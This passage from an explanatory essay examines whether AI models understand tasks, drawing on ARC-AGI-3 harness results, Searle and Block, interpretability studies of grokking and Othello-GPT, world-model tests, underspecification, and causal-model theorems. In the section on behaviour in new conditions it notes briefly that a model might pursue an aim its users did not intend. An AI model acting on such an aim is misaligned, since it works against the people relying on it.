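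A model that fails such a test executes the task unreliably but may still understand it. De Regt's criterion, that someone who understands a theory can see its consequences without exact calculation, would suit these cases better. For the Tower of Hanoi, a tester could ask which disc has to move last, or whether one more disc would roughly double the number of moves.

### Games that come without rules

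In all these tests, the model was given the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 135 small computer games in which the player has to discover the rules. The player sees a grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Most of the games are private, to stop developers from preparing models for them.

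#### How the scoring works

A player earns credit for finishing a level, and more credit for finishing it in few actions:

level score = (actions a typical human needed / actions the model needed)²

Beating the human figure earns a little extra, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, and the total is out of 15. Suppose a typical person needs 20 actions for every level, and a model finishes three levels and then gets stuck:

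| Level | Model's actions | Level score | Points toward the game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 40 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 4% | 0.8 |
| 4 and 5 | not finished | 0% | 0 |

The model finished three of the five levels and scored 10.8%. Testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level.

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%. A model that finished the first level of every game, using five times as many actions as a human, would score only 0.27%, so scores this low don't necessarily mean total failure.

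The human score of 100% reflects how the foundation selected the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished it, so the score does not mean that a typical person finishes every game. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

#### What the replays showed

Because the benchmark records every action, ARC Prize could look for the causes of failure. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May, covered 160 replays from two models that both scored under 0.5%. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

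The most common problem was that a model correctly saw what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth action that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped the container in paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy the pattern on the screen. The models also mistook games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following rules that didn't apply.

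Models beat some levels with a wrong theory of the rules, and ARC Prize concluded that beating a level is not the same as understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. That level could be beaten without the real rule, which involved pushing and matching shapes. The second level required that rule, but Opus 4.7 kept to a version of its theory and made no progress.

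GPT-5.5 failed differently. It often identified the right idea but did not settle on it. In a game about mirror images, it identified the mirroring but still suggested that the game might be Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi.

#### A player who forgets its own thoughts

Two months later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness partly caused the failure. The harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind the moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

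OpenAI reran the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol. As in its products, it kept the model's reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

This changes how we should interpret some of the replays. A model that can't remember its reasoning might well keep reconsidering which game it is playing, as GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI did not rerun that model, so we can't tell how much of its trouble came from forgetting. Opus 4.7's theory about teleporting is harder to explain by forgetting, since the model held on to a false idea.

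ARC Prize had kept its harness plain because it did not want to measure how cleverly people had prepared a model for its games. Before the launch, researchers had built harnesses around a few public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on others. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI that general settings are acceptable if any customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

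#### From 62.7% to 99.9%

ARC Prize has since tested models in two ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. A "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and condensing long conversations. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives later figures from the results that the foundation released in December. These are the scores, in percent:

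| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2's second score without naming the harness, but its scores for the other models match their adapter scores. If Fable 5.2's second score also came from the adapter, the ranking depends on the harness, because Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

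With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need to explore more than people even after they could win. Astra recorded objects, rules and plans in its notes, using a compact shorthand it made up for each game. This is close to what the May replays had shown was missing.

The adapter probably does more than keep private reasoning, since Astra still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the reasoning setting at "none." Keeping a good summary of the game so far may matter as much.

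### Does a harness reveal understanding or supply it?

Astra needed the better harness to reach the 99.9% score that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised when the model came out, but most of the difference between that score and GPT-5.6 Sol's must come from the models. Sol had the same kind of harness, which kept its reasoning and condensed its history, and it scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. If The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, were right, Sol should have done about as well as Astra.

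Strevens's rule that a person may use instruments but not help from others is one way to sort out such cases. An interpreter and a record of the model's own thoughts both count as instruments. Under this rule, GPT-5.4 gets full credit for its 79 Brainfuck problems because it built its generators itself, while Sonnet 4.6 gets only partial credit for its 64 because its helper code came from a stronger model's work.

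Some harnesses are harder to classify. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games where it had scored 13.3% and 38.3%. Games that went badly got a second run, and the better score counted. Schema gave the model a method of inquiry but no knowledge of the games, so the model still had to discover every rule. A player who understands how to approach an unfamiliar game would not need a harness to impose that method. Schema's score is therefore good evidence that the model can work out rules, but weaker evidence that it would try to do so unprompted.

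A tester can find out what a harness contributes by trying it with other models and on other tasks. If the harness supplies the answers, weak models should also succeed with it. Haiku 4.5 did not succeed with the Brainfuck helper code, which suggests that the code did not supply the answers. If the harness contains knowledge of particular tasks, its benefit should disappear on other tasks, as the benefit of the Duke harness did.

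Comparisons with people also depend on the harness. ARC Prize's human players remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so in that respect the adapter matches their conditions more closely than the standard harness does. But they had no scratch pad and could not run code, so a model that writes its own maze-solving program, as Astra did in another experiment, has an advantage over them. ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should manage with the standard harness by choosing for itself what to write down. That is a reasonable expectation, but a model that takes poor notes may still have understood the game while playing it.

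Some philosophers would deny that the harness must either reveal the model's understanding or supply it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook someone always carries and relies on can be part of that person's memory. By the same reasoning, the understanding might belong to the model and its harness together. Even so, the model might not keep that understanding when the harness changes. A company that runs Astra in software that throws away its reasoning after each step should expect a result closer to the 62.7% than to the 99.9%.

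## What a success shows, and what a model's internals add

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the better harness. Examiners may still wonder whether a system understands anything, even after it passes every test they can devise. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block each imagined a machine that would pass all such tests without understanding.

### The Chinese room and the lookup machine

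In 1980 Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply the book gives, and passes it back. His answers convince the people outside that he is a native speaker. Searle concludes that he still understands no Chinese, and that a computer doesn't either, since it too only follows rules about symbols.

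The best-known reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the book, do all the work in his head, and still not know what a single character means.

Some critics of language models make a similar point. As Mitchell and Krakauer describe their view, understanding the word "tickle" means connecting it to a sensation, which a language model has never had. In a 2022 survey, 480 language-processing researchers were evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51% agreeing that it could.

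Understanding a task, as defined here, means grasping how the task works, which is different from knowing what words mean. Suppose someone passes Searle a note in Chinese asking for 27 + 35 in base 9. To produce 63, the rules in his book must make the answer depend on the base. Searle may have no idea that he is adding, but he is following a procedure that responds correctly to a changed rule. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to inferring from good answers that a system knows what words mean than to inferring that it grasps how the task works.

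Block's 1981 machine has no such procedure. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's reply, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. It would answer what-if questions as well as any others, but Block held that all the intelligence it showed belonged to its programmers.

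### What a lookup table can't do

Nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation has only 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to store, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this, but he was arguing about what intelligence is, and he could use an impossible machine to show that intelligence involves more than behavior. A tester wants to know what produces a real machine's answers, so it matters how many conversations the machine would have to store.

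The table for two-digit sums had 8,100 entries. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, so a table of sums for every pair would need 8.1 × 10¹⁹ entries. A model with a trillion weights that stored one sum in each weight would hold about one in 80 million of those sums. If it correctly adds even a few pairs picked at random, it is not looking up the answers.

That result doesn't rule out every narrow procedure. The school method for base 10 also adds ten-digit numbers correctly but fails in base 9.

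New cases also have to be hard enough to distinguish one procedure from another. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until all are full. A move is legal if the column has space left, so a program that picks columns at random, without keeping a record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

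### Proofs of open problems

A model cannot produce a proof that nobody had found before by recalling a stored answer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

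Blind trial and error doesn't plausibly explain such results either. People working with the AI model Fable also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Something in the model must have guided the search. It could have been a general grasp of the subject, or a huge stock of narrower techniques that the model tried until one worked. The finished result looks the same in both cases.

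The Riemann proof also doesn't show how much of the success was Claude's. Alpöge guided the approach, but he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

A proof can establish that a theorem is true without making clear what its truth depends on. This proof covers a whole family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, as Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That is a good sign, because it means the argument doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one function. A tester could also ask the model which steps would fail if one of the assumptions were weaker. Success in number theory is little evidence about other tasks, such as scheduling, where a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still set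 a call for 3 a.m. because it never considered what the call was for.

### How researchers look inside

Even a very good test result doesn't show how the model produced it, so Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that researchers should also examine how models process information. One of their examples is a set of stories that psychologists use to test whether children understand that another person can hold a false belief. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on the original stories but much worse on slightly altered ones. Even if a model passed the altered stories too, it might do so through a different process from a child's. Mancoridis and colleagues raise the same worry about exams designed for people.

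One way to examine a network's internals is *probing*, in which researchers record its internal activity and train a second, usually simple, program to read some fact from it, such as whether a sentence is about a politician. But the program may be able to read a fact that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where a good enough decoder could work out the word from the ripples even though the pond doesn't use it.

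To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes as expected. Millière and Buckner take this standard from Woodward's account of causation. Pfungst used the same method to confirm that the horse Hans was responding to the questioner's head movements.

### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use such findings to argue against the view that language models roughly approximate Block's machine. They start from the idea that understanding consists in grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

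**Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a *feature*, a direction in the model's internal activity, that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages and to pictures of it. Only that bridge produced the feature's strongest activity. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what physical form it had, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature affected what the model wrote.

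**State-of-the-world understanding** connects things into facts, including facts that change. The main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. A player who traps a row of the opponent's discs flips them to their own color, so one move can change much of the board. Researchers trained the network without any games that began with a particular move, about a quarter of all possible games, and it still predicted legal moves in those games.

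Researchers used probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. They then altered the activity representing one disc, as if it had been flipped from black to white. After this change, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. It was therefore using its record of the board to choose moves, at least for most of the game. Near the end, it seemed to rely more on simpler rules.

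**Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that learned to add.

### From memorizing sums to rotating a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

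The model soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it had not trained on, as a stored table of answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the new method from the network's weights:

1. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and represents it by its cosine and sine. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the angle goes around the circle as a runs from 0 to 113.
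2. It adds the angles for a and b using the school formulas for cos(x + y) and sin(x + y). Full turns make no difference to a cosine or sine, so the network never has to subtract 113.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With k = 1, the answer 14 would score 0.998 in the example, almost as much as the correct 13. The network avoids near ties by adding up scores from five frequencies. These are the scores for three possible answers to 55 + 71 if all five count equally, which is roughly what the network does:

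| Frequency k | 13 (correct) | 14 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, the answer 21 scores almost the same as 13, but the other four frequencies separate them. When Nanda and colleagues removed all five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Removing every frequency except those five improved its accuracy slightly.

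They also found that the network built the rotation method before its test scores jumped. During training, a penalty on large weights gradually removed the memorized answers, and the scores rose only while this was happening. So for a while the network contained a general method but still failed on new sums. A tester who saw only its answers would have concluded that it had only memorized the training set.

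Beckmann and Queloz count the finished network as having principled understanding, since one rule replaced thousands of separate facts. By the definition used here, its understanding is only partial, because it has captured how the answer depends on the two numbers but can't respond to a change in the rule. The number 113 is part of every angle, just as ten is part of the school procedure, and the network has no input for a different modulus.

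Other networks may learn the same sums differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism. Researchers can also miss a compact method by analyzing a network with the wrong tool. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that this appearance came from a form of analysis suited to addition.

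The multiplying network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 modulo 7.) A network that adds the exponents can therefore use a rotation method again. So failing to find a general method in a network is only weak evidence that it has none.

### Many small rules at once

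Larger models trained on ordinary text seem to do arithmetic less tidily. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them, including Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model affected its answers, they replaced one part's activity at a time with its activity during a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed.

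In Llama3-8B, the parts that Nikankin and colleagues identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. If the correct answer is 158, no single rule produces it, but many raise its score a little, and together they make it the top answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a table of stored sums nor a general algorithm.

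A set of crude rules can give exact answers over some range. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating that the total is around 92 and partly by working out that it ends in 5. The only number from 86 to 98 that ends in 5 is 95, so combining the two results gives the exact answer as long as the estimate of 92 is off by no more than 6.

The mechanism also helps predict where a model might fail. A neuron tuned to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with seven-digit numbers, so a model that relies on such neurons should do worse as numbers get longer, unless it has other rules for them. But Nikankin and colleagues had the models answer immediately, whereas a model that writes out its steps can follow the procedure taught in school, one column at a time, and use its heuristics only for single digits.

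### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks trained on routes through Manhattan had learned a map of its streets, which had 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next direction. One network trained on shortest routes and another on random walks.

Both networks did very well by the usual measures. The shortest-route network found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places, and nearly all its turns were legal. A probe trained on its activity correctly identified the network's current intersection 91% of the time.

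Vafa and colleagues then used two stricter tests. The first checked whether a network gave the same possible directions after two different routes to the same corner, when the destination was also the same. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1, and the wandering network scored 0.50. The second checked whether a network detected the differences in possible directions after two routes to different corners. The shortest-route network detected 20% of these differences, and the wandering network detected nearly all of them.

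The weaknesses mattered once there were detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These are the percentages of valid routes:

| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random wandering | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

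If a typical route has 40 steps and each step has a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of all routes will include at least one. The shortest-route network lost 30 percentage points, so nearly every detour would have led to an invalid route.

The wandering network was larger and trained on many more routes, which may explain part of its advantage. But a third network of the same size, trained on 31 million routes that were close to the shortest, also failed completely when half the steps were detours. Variety in the training routes seems to have mattered more than size. Even the wandering network hadn't learned an accurate map, because the routes it gave implied streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

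The same paper complicates the evidence from Othello. A network trained on random games played almost perfectly when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the championship network's choices depended on more of the board, as an expert's would. This evidently didn't make it reliable in positions experts would never reach.

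### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

A year later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar test in physics. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he knew their orbits were ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, which Ben started from when he worked out the fall of a stone. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned anything like Newton's law.

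Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on a planet, giving it 1% of the correct forces for our solar system. Its estimates of the rest were poor.

In a larger version of the experiment, researchers searched for the formula that best described the forces the network predicted in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and didn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

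Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the missing values were poor. All three could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they resemble Strevens's physics student, who knows about a force but misses it in an unfamiliar arrangement. The test was small, and much stronger models have appeared since.

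The orbit network's failure depended on how it received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If r₀ is a planet's last position, r₁ its current one and a its acceleration, then after another short interval Δt it will be at about

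r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)²

The planet's acceleration depends only on its position. When Liu and colleagues gave the network only two positions, a probe could read the force from the network's activity almost perfectly (an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect). When they gave it 100, the probe read the force less well (about 0.9) but could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The first network seemed to predict the orbit from the force, as Newton did, and the second from the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler did.

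The Kepler-like network made more accurate predictions because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise, so an ordinary test would rank it higher. But if a passing star knocked a planet onto a new course, the Newton-like network could continue from the next two positions, while the Kepler-like network would still be fitting an ellipse to points from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues expect the Newton-like network to do better in unfamiliar conditions but didn't test this. They also probed the network's activity without changing it, so they showed that the force could be read from the activity but not that the network used it.

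### Do the internals matter?

Barman and colleagues would judge all these systems by what they can do, and the Manhattan experiment gives that view some support. The probe of the network's internal activity suggested that the network tracked its location. Vafa and colleagues exposed the faulty map with better questions about which directions were possible, and these required access only to the network's output probabilities.

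But knowing the mechanism can help a tester decide which questions to ask next. Once Nanda and colleagues had found that every angle their network used depended on the modulus 113, they didn't need a test to know that it couldn't handle another modulus. Similarly, a tester who finds neurons tuned to small ranges of numbers has a reason to try longer numbers. Used this way, evidence from inside a model adds to the tests of ability, and nobody has to decide whether understanding is an inner state.

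A good mechanism inside a model doesn't guarantee good answers, because other mechanisms may override it. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of stored answers, crude rules and general methods that all run at once. They describe research on models that had a working mechanism for logical deduction but were still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible, such as "all apples are vegetations." They conclude that such models don't warrant the kind of trust people give to someone who works from a few clear principles, even when the models' answers are mostly right.

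Internal evidence could be most useful for checking an explanation. Leyton-Brown and Shoham let a tester skip many questions if a system supplies its exact procedure, but they have to assume that the system uses it. Interventions can test that assumption. So far, though, researchers have the most complete accounts of networks they could instead test on every input, such as the modular-addition network with its 12,769 sums. They can't test every input to a model that advises doctors, and in models of that size they have mostly traced the mechanisms behind particular prompts.

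## What the tests predict about behaviour in new conditions

A hospital that uses a model to advise its doctors will give it cases that nobody tested. Suppose the model has passed a wide range of variants and perturbations. Anyone who trusts it with the new cases because of those results relies on an argument like this:

- The model handled the changes in the tests, so it grasps how the correct answer depends on what changed.
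- That grasp also covers conditions outside the tests.
- So the model will stay reliable in those conditions.

The inference from passing the tests to behaving as intended in new conditions can fail at each step. A model may pass the test variants by following a rule that doesn't cover the whole task. It may understand the dependences that the tests varied but miss one that matters only in the new conditions. Even a model that understands the new conditions may still make mistakes or pursue an aim its users didn't intend.

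### Two perfect scores at one depot

Suppose two systems at a parcel depot decide which parcels need gentle handling. System A looks for glass in an X-ray of each parcel, and system B looks for a red sticker. During training and testing, the staff put stickers on all the parcels that contained glass and on no others, so both systems score 100%. A new depot, where half the parcels contain glass, puts stickers on half of its parcels at random:

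| Parcel | Share of parcels | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, sticker | 25% | right | right |
| Glass, no sticker | 25% | right | wrong |
| No glass, sticker | 25% | right | wrong |
| No glass, no sticker | 25% | right | right |

System A still scores 100%, but B falls to 50%, no better than chance. B's accuracy always equals the share of parcels on which the sticker and the contents agree. It would be 90% at a depot that gets one sticker in ten wrong, and zero at a depot that uses red stickers for parcels without glass.

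Testing on more parcels from the old depot would not distinguish A from B, and training on those parcels rewards both equally. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process *underspecified* when it could produce many systems that score about equally well on cases like the training data. If those systems behave differently in other conditions, the kind developers get may depend on chance.

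In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The copies averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor guide to how well it would handle damaged pictures. Copies that handled one kind of damage well, such as pixelation, did not reliably handle another well, such as low contrast, so a tester who tried only one kind would have learned little about the others.

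D'Amour and colleagues compared two neural networks that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random seed used for the last stage of training. The relationship between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same in both networks on the four types of camera they had trained on, but differed markedly on a fifth type.

Some shortcuts are harder to remove because they improve the score. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks reflected a doctor's judgment, which may have used information that wasn't in the picture, so a network that ignored them could have scored lower on the original test. System A, by contrast, ignores the stickers and loses no accuracy at the old depot. Developers who suspect a shortcut like the stickers can therefore add parcels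 with misplaced stickers to the test and keep whichever system still does well.

Even a system with the right equations can be underspecified. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days, so early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D. D'Amour and colleagues point out that data from the first weeks reveal only this difference. Here are two invented diseases that look the same at first:

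| | β | D | Early growth rate | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long illness | 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 a day | 30% |
| Short illness | 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 a day | 4.5% |

In both scenarios, cases rise by about 22% a day. A forecaster could fit the early data perfectly and still be wrong about the peak by a factor of more than six. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help, but more early case counts would not.

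### When a better score carries over

Despite such examples, models that do better on an ordinary test usually do better in new conditions too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to recognize images, and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data from another source. For 1,060 models that sorted pictures into ten everyday categories, accuracy on the familiar kind of data accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new data, after a standard rescaling of the percentages. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. Models often lost accuracy on the new data, but their ranking stayed nearly the same.

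This result is compatible with the one about the 50 copies, because Miller and colleagues' models ranged from weak to strong, whereas the copies had almost identical scores. A test score can therefore help a buyer choose between a weak model and a strong one, but it is a poor way to choose between two models with nearly equal scores.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one, models had to spot tumors in tissue images from a hospital that wasn't in the training data and prepared its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when the training data contain errors and many irrelevant features, models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse in new conditions.

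The evidence on language models is also mixed. *GLUE-X* (2022) found the same linear relationship overall, but the relationship was extremely weak on some tasks, including deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether success on one unfamiliar test predicts success on another. They trained language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other. At many points during training, they tested each model on seven other datasets. Because a model that improves on the original task tends to improve everywhere, they first worked out the score to expect on each dataset from the model's ordinary accuracy. They then compared what was left over:

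leftover = actual score − expected score

If models had a general ability to cope with unfamiliar data, a model that scored higher than expected on one unfamiliar dataset would tend to do so on others. Boglioni and colleagues found no such pattern. For the same two datasets, the differences between actual and expected scores could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another. The largest OPT model scored 96% on the kind of data it had trained on, 86% on one unfamiliar dataset and 50% on another, which is no better than guessing. The models tested had at most 32 billion weights and did only one type of task, so frontier models may behave more consistently.

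In Romanou and colleagues' tests of newer models, a single harmless edit changed the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases, though chance may explain some of those changes.

A few experiments have checked directly whether a test of understanding predicts behaviour under new conditions. In one, the taxi-route network that did worse on stricter tests of its street map was also the one that failed when it had to take detours. This result is encouraging, but it compares only a handful of small networks on one task. Researchers have not yet shown that a commercial model's score on variants predicts how often it will fail in use.

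### What coping with every change would require

A shortcut can keep working under some changes in conditions but not all. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system which makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which specifies what affects what and how strongly.

*Regret* measures a system's decisions by the gap between the average payoff of the best possible policy and that of the system's policy. A system has low regret under a wide set of changes if this gap stays small whichever part of the environment someone alters. The system is told what has changed but can't retrain.

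A harbor program that decides whether a boat goes out shows why this takes causal knowledge. Staying in costs 3, going out in a storm costs 10, and going out in calm weather costs nothing. The boat should therefore stay in when the chance of a storm is above 30%. Suppose the chance is 10% on an ordinary day and 20% when someone lowers the air pressure. A tester describes imaginary days on which someone sets off a storm with probability q, and otherwise makes one other change that leaves the chance of a storm at p. The overall chance is q + (1 − q)p, and a perfect program keeps the boat in once this passes 30%:

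| Other change | p | Value of q at which the program switches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 22% |
| Someone lowers the air pressure | 20% | 12.5% |
| Someone sets the barometer needle to "low" | 10% | 22% |

The tester can work out p from the switching point. This point moves when the air pressure changes but not when the needle does, so the program treats pressure as a cause of storms and the needle only as a sign of them. A program that treated the needle as a cause would also switch at 12.5% in the bottom row. If q were 15%, it would keep the boat in, for a loss of 3, when going out would give an average loss of 2.35. Its regret would be 0.65.

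In their proof, Richens and Everitt use switching points like these to reconstruct the whole causal model behind the payoff. If the system's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors proportional to the regret. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out good decisions after any such change.

The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the relevant part of the environment, such as a doctor sorting patients by risk. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that, judging by its title, reaches the same result for decisions that do affect it. The theorem also excludes tasks where the same decision is best in every environment, and a few finely balanced environments where a change would never alter the best decision.

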